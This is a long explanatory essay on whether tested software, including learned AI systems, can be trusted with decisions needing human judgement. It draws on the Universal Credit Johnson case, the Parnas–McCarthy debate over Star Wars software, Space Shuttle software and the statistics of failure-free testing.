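# Trusting Tested Computers with Decisions That Need Human Judgement

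## The question and the terms it depends on

The delegation of decisions to computers is a subject in software engineering, computer ethics and public law. The central question is whether people may let a computer they have carefully specified and tested make a decision that would otherwise need human judgement. The argument goes back at least to the 1970s, when programs that recommended treatments to doctors gave it practical importance. Engineers have mostly argued about what tests can show, and philosophers about what judgement is and who is responsible for the result. The systems range from ordinary programs, whose rules programmers write, to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that get their behaviour from training on data.

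### A monthly benefit decision

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Each month a computer works out the award from what the claimant earned during an "assessment period", a month that begins on the date of the original claim. Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of the month. When the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, she was paid early, so two salaries could fall in one assessment period and none in the next. By her own figures, the computer awarded her about £480 for a period with two salaries, about £750 with one and over £900 with none.

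The swings did not cancel out, because the work allowance, the amount parents can earn before their award starts to fall, went unused in any period with no recorded pay. In 2018 the allowance was £192 for someone in Johnson's position, and the award fell by 63p for every pound earned above it, so each unused allowance cost her about £121. On her dates this happened four times that year, for a total of £484, close to the £500 a year she told the court she was losing.

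Johnson and three other working mothers challenged the government. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found nothing wrong with the arithmetic. The regulation bases earnings on "the actual amounts received in that period", and the computer had added up those amounts. But the judges held that the minister's refusal to make an exception for a group that might number 85,000 claimants was irrational in law, which they described as a very high threshold. New rules followed in November. According to Osborne's *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, they let officials split a double payment between two periods where that gives a more accurate result.

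Suppose an official had to choose before the launch whether to leave this decision to the computer, and had a report that it had passed every test. The official would still have needed to know what the testers compared the results with, how closely the test cases resembled real claimants' lives, and whether the regulation would do what ministers wanted.

### Specification, intent and the rest

A *specification* is a written statement of what a system must do, which someone can check the system against. For Universal Credit, it consists of the regulations and any technical documents the programmers drew from them. *Intent* is what the people who want the system need it to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Ministers had said many times that the new benefit should make work pay. Johnson told the court that it sometimes seemed easier to be unemployed, because then at least her income would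 be steady.

In a *specification error* like this one, the system meets its specification and still does the wrong thing. Nobody seems to have chosen this outcome knowingly. The judges found nothing in the policy papers to show that anyone had raised the problem with the minister. But the department also wanted a calculation that a machine could do cheaply for millions of households, within seven days of the end of each period, and that aim favoured simple inputs. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* traces the double counting to the design of the computer system, while the judges traced it to the regulation. Both accounts can be true, since the drafters wrote the regulation for a computer to apply.

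Any specification describes the world in a limited vocabulary, based on a simplified picture called the *domain model* (unrelated to AI models). In Johnson's case, the domain model included periods, payments and the dates payments arrived, but not the month a salary was *for*. One official's evidence also seemed to assume that employers who pay early still report the contractual pay day to the tax authority. Official guidance told employers to do this, and if these women's employers had followed it, the women whose contractual pay day was the last day of the month would not have had the problem.

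A *fault* is a defect in a system, and a *failure* is an occasion when the system does the wrong thing. A fault can remain in a program for years before some input triggers it, so engineers count the two separately. Whether Johnson's £480 award was a failure depends on the definition. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, define an error in software as a failure to satisfy the specification, and by that definition the computer made none. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for the American space agency NASA, measures failure against what the user requires. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), say a service can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification "did not adequately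 describe the system function". This broader usage is better for questions of delegation, because a tenant in arrears is no better off if the program matched the regulation.

A *test oracle* is whatever is used to judge whether a test's output is right. It may be a rule, a reference program or a human expert, and the choice affects which errors testing can find. A second program written from the same regulation would have agreed with the first on every one of Johnson's awards, but a welfare adviser with her payslips could have seen that her income had not doubled, because she earned a fixed monthly wage.

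The *operational profile* is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, that a system meets in real use. In Rushby's example, a text editor has a 97% chance of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only an 83% chance when a hacker does, because the two place different demands on the same program. Universal Credit's profile has many cases clustered at the end of the month. The last working day is by far the most common monthly pay day in Britain, and many people claim at the end of a month because that is when jobs tend to finish. Testers who paired claim dates with pay days at random would therefore have met Johnson's pattern less often than the real system did.

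*Verification* checks a system against its specification, and *validation* checks it against intent. Avižienis and colleagues use "validation" for checking the specification, whereas Rushby means a direct demonstration that the finished code satisfies the user's original requirements. In both senses, validation involves checking against what people wanted, beyond what the specification says. On the Court of Appeal's reading of the regulation, the treatment of Johnson's pay would have passed if verification had been the only check.

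### Correct, reliable, safe, trustworthy

When people say that software works, they may mean that it is correct, reliable, safe or trustworthy. Correct software meets its specification. Reliable software seldom fails, and engineers express reliability as the probability that the software runs without failure over a stated number of cases or period of use. Safe software does not cause harm. Trustworthy software is software that people have good grounds to depend on.

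A system can be correct and still be unsafe. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software had to prevent the pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air, and the requirement the programmers received was to disable reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The runway was wet, and the aircraft skimmed over the water without its wheels turning. The software disabled reverse thrust, as the requirement specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

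A program can also be reliable without being correct. The Universal Credit regulations start certain assessment periods on 27 February, or on 28 February in a leap year. A program without the leap-year clause would be incorrect, yet it could run for three years in a row without a failure from that cause. Safety is different from reliability as well. A radiotherapy machine that shuts itself down twice a week is unreliable, but it may be quite safe if it never gives an overdose. A machine that gives a lethal dose once in 100,000 treatments is unsafe despite its excellent reliability figure.

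Trustworthiness depends on evidence as well as on the system. Jackson compares this to a file from an unknown website, which does not count as safe merely because it happens to carry no virus. Likewise, nobody has a reason to rely on a faultless program that nobody has examined, while a program with known faults can be trustworthy if there is good evidence that those faults do little damage. Engineers sometimes set out the grounds for relying on a system in a safety case, a structured argument with its supporting evidence. Trust is different from trustworthiness. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and add that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative. This definition fits a benefit claimant's position fairly well.

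### Advising and deciding

A computer *advises* when a person makes the decision after seeing its output, and it *decides* when its output takes effect without that step. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to prescribe. A doctor answered its questions about laboratory results, allergies and the site of an infection, and the program applied more than 200 rules to produce a recommendation. It could display the rules behind the recommendation, and the doctor then chose what to prescribe.

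In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make a benefit decision. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the Department for Work and Pensions maintains that it does not make automated decisions and only automates processing steps that follow rules. JUSTICE nevertheless found that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in decisions. According to a commentary in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, too little human oversight of such systems may amount to unlawful delegation.

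In practice, a computer's output is advice rather than a decision if someone with the time, information and authority to change it looks at it first. Officials told the Court of Appeal that correcting one award like Johnson's by hand would take about an hour and a half. With millions of awards a month, hardly any could get that attention. An organisation can also turn advice into a decision by requiring its staff to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites the ethicist K. Cass's view that experts who must follow a program's advice whatever they think of it no longer act voluntarily.

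The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the authority. Likewise, a computer may be good at a decision that nobody has authorized it to make, or have authority over one it handles badly.

Systems also differ in how they came by their behaviour. Programmers wrote the rules in MYCIN and in the Universal Credit calculator. Arthur Samuel's program for checkers (draughts), which Moor discusses, scored each board position with a formula that gave weights to features of the position, and it adjusted those weights over many games, some of them against itself. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a champion, using weights that no one had written down. A *learned system* is one whose behaviour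 comes from training in this way. Both learned systems and systems of written rules may advise or decide.

### The argument for delegation

*Judgement* means deciding well in a case where the available rules do not settle the answer. A lower court's reading of the Universal Credit regulation would have required a lot of it, because officials would sometimes have had to adjust earnings to fit the period they relate to. This is easy for a monthly salary but much harder for a bonus that rewards six months of sales, or for a tradesman who is paid partly before the job and partly afterwards. The Court of Appeal rejected the lower court's reading partly because Parliament had meant a computer to do the sum, "rather than a DWP officer able to make an evaluative determination" (DWP is the Department for Work and Pensions). But Lady Justice Rose, who gave the leading judgment, thought that programmers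 could deal with Johnson's own problem by rule. Her rule would have the program move the second of two roughly equal payments into the next period when pay day coincides with the end of the period and falls on a non-banking day.

The case for giving a computer a decision that would otherwise need such judgement rests on four premises:

1. Testing can show that the system meets its specification as often as the stakes require.
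2. The specification captures intent in the conditions that the system will meet.
3. People can specify the judgement that the task needs, or can check its results.
4. People may give a decision to a system that satisfies premises 1 to 3.

The conclusion is that people may leave the decision to a computer that has passed on all three counts. Moor defends a similar conclusion. He thinks a computer's competence at a given kind of decision is an empirical question that needs rigorous testing. He then asks whether letting the computer decide would serve human goals and values better than having people decide.

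The first three premises can be true of one system and false of another, so a critic may reject them for aircraft software and accept them for payroll software. The fourth is a moral claim, which a critic can deny and still accept the rest. Premise 3 has two halves because people can sometimes recognise a good answer without being able to write down how to reach it. Recognising a good answer is easiest under what Moor calls clear standards, where every decision is plainly right or wrong.

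Critics have disputed the argument at each point. Jackson denies premise 1 for critical systems, and Symons and Horner argue that neither testing nor any other method can verify software in all cases of interest. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, argued against premise 2 in the 1980s that a proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification fits the world. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, rejected premise 3 because, he held, all intelligent behaviour draws on human capacities that nobody can program.

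The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum strongly opposed premise 4. He held that computers "ought not be given such tasks" as judging or psychiatry, even if they sometimes reached correct decisions. Others would restrict it. Among the writers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, H. S. Thompson would bar computers from judging people unless the computers could recognise a shared humanity with them, and Arthur Kuflik would require people to oversee any computer they put in charge. Moor himself makes one exception, for decisions about what our basic goals and values should be.

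## How testing works, and the dispute over whether it can make software dependable

The first premise of the case for delegation is that testing can show a system meets its specification as often as the stakes require. A tester runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result, which a test oracle supplies. Testers can try only a few of the possible inputs, so most of the skill is in choosing them.

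### Choosing the tests

Testers who work from the specification write cases for each rule, including some that fall under it and some that do not. This can reveal a rule that the programmers forgot. Testers who studied only the code would miss it, because there is no code for it.

Testers who work from the code measure *coverage*, the share of the program that their tests have run. Full *statement coverage* means the tests have run every instruction at least once. Full *branch coverage* means every yes-or-no decision in the program has gone both ways. Neither measure shows whether the results were right, so testers still need the oracle to check them.

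Suppose a benefit rule gives a supplement to people over 65, but the programmer writes the condition as "65 or over", so the program gives the wrong answer only for 65-year-olds. A tester who tries the ages 30 and 70 will miss the error, because the program correctly refuses the first person and pays the second. These two tests still reach full branch coverage.

| Age | Rule: over 65 | Code: 65 or over |
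|---|---|---|
| 30 | no supplement | no supplement |
| 65 | no supplement | supplement |
| 70 | supplement | supplement |

*Boundary testing* targets this kind of slip. The tester finds each limit in the specification and tries values on it and to either side. Here those are 64, 65 and 66, and 65 exposes the fault. Random testing might also find the fault. A tester who draws ages at random from 0 to 99 has a 1 in 100 chance of picking 65 each time, and needs 69 draws for a better than even chance of picking it. A computer can generate millions of random inputs, but the tester needs an oracle for each one.

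Branch coverage can also miss faults in decisions that combine several conditions. Suppose the supplement went only to people over 65 who live alone, and the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and". Testing a 70-year-old who lives alone and a 30-year-old who does not would again give full branch coverage and two correct answers. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. The tester must therefore try someone who meets only one condition, such as a 70-year-old living with family, whom the program would wrongly pay. Tests using only the ages 30 and 70 can satisfy MC/DC but would still miss the fault at 65. The American safety standard for aircraft software, DO-178B, requires MC/DC. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), Jackson called MC/DC extremely costly and wrote that studies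 had yet to substantiate its benefits.

For the simple supplement, a tester could try every age from 0 to 120. Most programs have many more possible inputs. One that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. With two such numbers there are 2<sup>128</sup> combinations, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and the same computer would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years. A computer a million times faster would still need about 10<sup>16</sup> years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old. Many programs also depend on stored data and on the order and timing of earlier events, which multiply the cases further.

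Testers therefore let one input stand for many. They assume a program that is right about a 30-year-old will also be right about a 31-year-old.

### Parnas's case against "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", was to use computers to detect missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons against them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years, resigned from its computing panel on 28 June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

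Parnas began with the older branches of engineering, where engineers describe most of their products with continuous functions, in which a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output. If they keep the parts within their normal operating range, the product won't behave unexpectedly between the points they have tested. Digital devices before computers had so few states (distinct internal conditions) that testers could try them all. Computer hardware has many more, but its makers build it largely from copies of small circuits and can test one such circuit exhaustively.

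Software has even more states, little repetition and no continuity. Success on one case is therefore weak evidence of success on the next, as the example of the 65-year-old shows. Programmers can reduce the problem by dividing a program into small, orderly parts, but Parnas thought that people could not fully grasp all the ways the parts might interact. He did not expect better technology to remove the difference. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had already listed the lack of continuity among the obstacles to proving programs correct.

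Parnas knew that a lot of software works well enough to use. He explained this by calling programming "a trial and error craft". Companies release a program once the rate of new errors found has fallen to a level managers accept, and users find the rest. The armed forces also debugged software after putting it into use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

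SDI would rule out this way of working. The programmers could not know beforehand what the enemy's missiles and decoys would be like, or which of their own sensors and computers would survive the start of an attack. The program would have to meet strict deadlines under an unpredictable load. Nobody could rehearse the battle realistically, and it would be over before anyone could correct an error. He noted that even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then test flights, and that bugs still appeared in battle. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

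Commander James Offutt, the SDI office's deputy director for battle management, answered that computer simulation of possible events could provide a realistic testing programme, though he said current programming techniques would "probably" not be reliable enough (Mohr 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). But a simulator contains its makers' assumptions about the enemy, which may be wrong. The Patriot missile defence had hit all six of its targets on the test range before the 1991 Gulf War. In the war, Iraq's Scud missiles broke up as they fell and corkscrewed through the air, and the Patriot missed at least 28 times in 29 attempts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. By the Army's account, an improved version stopped nine missiles out of nine in 2003, although Patriot batteries also shot down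 a British and an American aircraft. This history fits Parnas's description of a craft whose practitioners learn from use.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were claiming an authority they did not have. In his July notes *Computing for SDI*, McCarthy (1985) wrote that "no law of computer science" rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He argued that nobody yet knew what the SDI programs would have to do, because the weapons and sensors were still at the research stage. Programmers already wrote code for emergencies too dangerous or expensive to stage. They could test such code in simulations harsher than reality and prove parts of it correct mathematically.

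His best example was the software for AT&T's electronic telephone exchanges, which by his account worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. It is hard to know how strongly this example supports his case. He put the program at about 10 million instructions in July and at close to 50 million lines in August, when he used the example again in *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985). He gave no record of its failures, and a telephone company can repair an exchange after it fails.

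Martin Moore, a software analyst, offered a closer parallel in the *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), which Peter Neumann moderated. Moore had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys stray missiles. Testing it fully would have meant blowing up a missile just for practice. If the system failed to act, thousands of people could die, and a false alarm could kill the crew of a Space Shuttle. Moore still judged the risk acceptably low. His example shows that people do rely on software they cannot fully test, though no enemy was trying to confuse that system.

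Parnas replied to McCarthy in the same forum that he had claimed only "that we cannot know that the program has been debugged", a "much weaker and safer" position than saying that nobody could write and debug it. McCarthy was right that computer science contains no law of the kind he described, but a government deciding whether to rely on a defence needs evidence that this particular program works. Peter Karp, another contributor, sensibly argued that theory neither allowed a proof that such a program was correct nor showed that a proof was impossible, so the useful question was what people with experience of large systems expected. McCarthy had admitted that he did not know the literature on software engineering.

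By September, McCarthy was arguing in Neumann's forum that if the physics allowed a good defence, people could write and verify the programs, although it would be "quite difficult". He suggested identifying the most serious potential bugs and putting the most effort into avoiding them. He had also said that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack. McCarthy (1987) added in a letter that if the programs were well tested, the remaining bugs were unlikely to appear in a single attack. That is reasonable if the attack resembles the tests, but an enemy would have good reason to plan one that did not.

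Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day that August with the panel Parnas had left, reported in Neumann's forum that its members accepted Parnas's criticisms of existing methods but hoped to change the problem into one they could solve. One suggestion was to put the software into orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watch how it behaved, but someone pointed out that this would leave the important parts of its behaviour untested. Horning would not have taken responsibility for producing the software, but he could not rule out that someone would eventually deploy some. He expected the builders to sacrifice reliability, because it is harder to see before deployment than other qualities. A study of the programme's testing needs, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, also found that the technology likely to be available fell short of what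 the system required.

### Halpern's defence of software

Two decades later, Mark Halpern (2005), who had been programming for nearly fifty years, made a fuller case for the optimists in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, an essay in *The New Atlantis*. He called software "the most docile, well-behaved tool ever developed" because testers can test it without damaging it, programmers can repair it cheaply and one piece at a time, it never wears out, and it always gives identical outputs for identical inputs under identical conditions. No piece of hardware has all these advantages.

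In his view, programs are full of bugs because customers will not pay for anything better. His copy of Microsoft Word cost about $200. He guessed thorough debugging would have brought the price closer to $2,000, and admitted he would probably not have paid it. Programmers also keep adding to their programs because it is so easy. He found support in a 1999 interview with Parnas, who said the biggest gains would come from putting old ideas into practice.

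A government that feared nuclear attack would be a different kind of customer, able to pay for tools that prevent whole classes of common bugs and for the most thorough testing available. Halpern accepted that proving a program free of defects was logically impossible and that nobody could stage a fully realistic test. He asked only for a defence reliable enough to deter a rational enemy, with a reasonable chance of stopping an irrational one. He also had a smaller task in mind than Parnas did, since he was thinking partly of a few missiles from North Korea or Iran.

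No one seems to have published a reply to the essay. Its four grounds are largely true of ordinary programs, and most are compatible with what Parnas wrote. If a program pays the supplement correctly to a 70-year-old today, it will do so next year, but it may still get the supplement wrong for a 65-year-old. Halpern's grounds explain why programmers can remove a fault for good once they know about it, but they do not show that testers will find it. Halpern also defined dependability as "consistency in reacting to given inputs", and a program that was wrong about every 65-year-old would meet that definition.

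The requirement of "identical conditions" is also harder to meet than it looks. The designers of the Patriot missile system expected it to run for a few hours at a time. In 1991 its crews kept it on for days, which its testers had not tried, and its control software built up a timing error that had never appeared when crews restarted the computer every few hours. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the error made the system miss a Scud on 25 February, and the Scud killed 28 Americans in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The corrected software arrived the next day.

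Halpern acknowledged that even easy repair has a drawback, because revised software returns immediately to its "pre-release condition". Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, reports estimates that an attempt to remove one error has a 5% to 50% chance of introducing another. If that chance stays the same for every repair, clearing 100 faults takes between about 105 and 200 repairs. Debugging is therefore workable even at the 50% rate, provided that somebody notices each new fault.

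### The Space Shuttle software

Halpern named the Space Shuttle among the American projects that had succeeded with huge amounts of programming. Its main flight software controlled most aspects of the spacecraft, and IBM was responsible for supplying it "error-free" (the quotation marks are Spector and Gifford's, in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*). Nancy Leveson, an engineer who specialises in the safety of complex systems, regards the shuttle software as proof that software need not be as unreliable as it usually is. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she credits it with an "extraordinarily low" level of errors in flight but rejects the claim that it had no bugs.

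One famous error appeared on 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first flight was due, when astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup software on the fifth onboard computer and could not. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, explains that the backup could not have started properly while the main software was running on the other four. Other errors were more dangerous, and Orr (2015) compiled those in the main software that had put crews' lives at risk, so that later designers could learn from them. He also cites NASA's estimates that the first flight had a 1 in 12 overall risk of losing the crew and vehicle, and a 1 in 600 risk that a software error would destroy the vehicle during ascent and the ejection seats would then fail to save the crew.

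On those figures, software accounted for about a fiftieth of the danger. This agrees with McCarthy (1985), who thought, in a December draft of *Statement on SDI*, that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had, though he was relying on newspaper reports. The first flight also supports his side, because astronauts depended on software that had never flown in orbit, and it worked.

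Testing was only part of how NASA achieved this. According to Leveson, the agency kept direct control of the software rather than leaving it to the company that built the hardware. The developers wrote detailed requirements before any code, reviewed the code, tested it extensively and realistically, and kept thorough records. They gave every later change the same attention. Managers believed that quality had to be built in from the start, and they collected data on the software for statistical analysis, as the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes. Good working conditions kept experienced people on the project for years, though NASA's *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* records problems with morale and an unstable workforce, chiefly between 1993 and 1998.

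Leveson gives no cost figure for this work, but says that high quality takes a desire for it and an investment of time and resources. She doubts that the Shuttle software succeeded only because it had a single customer, a narrow range of tasks and NASA's willingness to put quality before cost, as some people have suggested. Other large government projects, including new systems for the tax authority, the FBI and air traffic control, failed despite having one customer and plenty of money. She thinks NASA's close control made much of the difference. Small computer memories also helped by limiting how many features people could add.

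So Halpern was right that an organisation can get much better software if it is willing to pay and to restrain itself. The Shuttle is weaker evidence that a missile defence would be dependable, because it flew repeatedly for thirty years, its engineers corrected the software between flights, and no enemy chose its inputs. Most of its record comes from the cycle of use and correction that Parnas said SDI would never have. The record also resulted from the engineers' whole way of working, so it cannot show that testing alone would have justified the same trust. How many failure-free tests would justify a given reliability figure is a separate, statistical question.

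### Halpern's grounds applied to learned systems

Halpern was writing about programs whose rules are written by people. In 2026, many of the systems that organisations might trust with a decision are learned systems, and some of his four grounds apply to them better than others. The weights that training produces do not wear out, although a supplier may replace them with a new version. A learned system can give the same output every time if the weights, the input and all the software and hardware settings stay the same. In ordinary use the output often varies, because many text-generating models choose their words partly at random. A correct answer is then weaker evidence that the next answer will be correct, even if the question is the same.

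Testers can still run a learned system millions of times without harming it. But if the system can send email or spend money, the tests may do harm elsewhere unless testers isolate it from the real world.

Of the reasons for trusting tested software, easy piecemeal repair applies least well to learned systems. A learned system usually has no line of code in which someone could change "65 or over" to "over 65". Its developers can put a filter around it or train it further, but further training may also change answers that had nothing to do with the fault, so they have to repeat the old tests. Measuring coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests run, doesn't help much either. A typical neural network, the usual kind of learned system, does almost the same sequence of arithmetic for every input, so a single test can run nearly every statement in the program and reveal very little. In 2019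 Leveson went further and ruled out AI for nuclear command systems, arguing that nobody could give adequate assurance of it then or in the foreseeable future. She offered no measurements, and AI has changed a great deal since, but the difficulty of repairing learned systems and the limited value of coverage give her argument some support.

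## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

Testers who have run a program on thousands of cases without a failure can draw a definite conclusion about how often it fails. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra, but its conditions are hard to meet, and it is hard to find enough time for testing when the stakes require a very low failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*. It gets one case right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is high, a long run without failure is unlikely, so testers who see one can reject every value of *p* that puts the run's probability below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, they have *95% confidence* that *p* is lower than the values they rejected.

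To support a claim about *p* at this level, testers need enough cases to bring (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is −2.996, and for small *p* the denominator is very nearly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. So *n* failure-free cases support the claim that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free test cases needed is about 3 divided by the highest failure rate the claim allows. For a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 cases, the exact formula gives 29,956. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the exact number rises to 46,050. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases.

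Good systems often fail this test. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases on average has only a 5% chance of completing 29,956 cases without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. After a single failure, testers would need about 47,400 cases in all, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

### What the rule assumes

Test cases must come from the operational profile, so that each kind of case appears as often in the tests as in real use. The program that is wrong only about 65-year-olds fails 1% of tests if testers draw ages evenly from 0 to 99. But people are likely to apply for an over-65s' supplement at about the time they qualify, so the program's failure rate in use could be many times higher.

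Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the old and new mixes of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records will usually contain no instance of this. If that combination occurs now and then in a new installation, the software will fail there, even if the inputs match the old ones in every other respect. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

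Each case must also be independent of the cases before it. Software that keeps data between cases can break this condition, as the Patriot's did when its timing error built up. Engineers can often restore independence by resetting the software to the same starting state before each case, or by treating everything between two resets as one long case.

The system must stay the same throughout testing. Strictly, a repair or an upgrade resets the count of failure-free cases to zero, because the earlier cases tested a different program.

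The last condition is a perfect test oracle, one that reports every failure and gives no false alarms. If the oracle misses half the failures at random, *n* clean results support only a claim of about 6/*n*. An oracle that always misses the same kind of failure is worse. A second program written from the Universal Credit regulations would have missed the failures in Danielle Johnson's awards in the same way. Human experts can also miss failures, and they disagree with one another.

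### One failure in a billion

Airliners need far greater reliability than one failure in 10,000. Their critical systems are usually required to have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

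In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the cost of the equipment rarely allowed more than ten.

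Those are average waits for one failure, and a single failure is weak evidence about the true rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require the 10,000 copies to run for about 340 years without a failure.

### Why debugging records do not shorten the wait

Most programs fail often at first, then less often as programmers remove the faults. Analysts can fit a formula, called a *reliability growth model*, to the record of failures and repairs and use it to predict the program's current or future reliability. If these predictions were accurate at very low failure rates, testers would not need a million years of failure-free running.

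Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One of them, A1, still failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, but on only 0.08% after the sixth. On average, each repair cut its failure rate by about three quarters. A flight-control system that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so the requirement of 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight becomes 2.78 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input. If A1 kept improving at the same pace, it would reach this level after 23 bugs had been removed.

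Testers would have to find the bugs first, however. The 23rd is predicted to cause a failure about once in 107 trillion inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also assume that a trend seen over six repairs continues far beyond them, which nobody could check.

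The slowdown is general, because the bugs that inputs trigger most often tend to show up first. Later ones take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini report failure data from a military-style command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of running, the system had failed 40 times, and the estimated average time to the next failure had risen to 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, it had run for nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had not quite quadrupled. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

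Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that there is no limit to how much damage the latest repair may have done, and that the earlier record contains no information about it. For safety-critical software, he recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only failure-free operation since the repair. The rule of three then applies to that period alone.

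Growth models remain useful for ordinary software. Littlewood thinks they often predict accurately at modest levels of reliability, provided the tests resemble real use and analysts check each model's past predictions against what happened.

### Systems that make few decisions

Butler and Finelli's paper also shows that the long waits come mainly from the number of inputs a flight-control system handles, a result that gets less attention. A system that receives only one input a day has far fewer chances to fail in any ten hours, so each decision can be less reliable and the testers need fewer tests. If they can also run the tests one after another instead of one a day, they may finish in a reasonable time. The table shows the average wait for the first failure under the same requirement, with each test taking a tenth of a second.

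| Inputs in real use | Tests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 10<sup>10</sup> | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 4.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 1.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli thought these times were optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to check every answer. They set the result aside because their subject was real-time software, which does not normally include such systems. The result matters much more for decisions that people might hand to a computer, because many of these, such as shutting down a reactor or approving a loan, are made one at a time and do not depend on the previous one.

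Computers have also become faster. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports tests of a control algorithm already in use. His system ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, and spent most of that time on the oracle. With 32 cores, it could run 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes. If none fails, that is enough to support a claim of at most one failure in a million, at 99% confidence.

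That speed depends on an automatic oracle. Officials needed an hour and a half to correct an award like Johnson's. If a person spent that long checking each of 29,956 test cases, the work would take about 25 working years.

### Adding what assessors already know

An assessor usually has some evidence about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics provides a way to count that evidence. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises these probabilities after seeing the test results.

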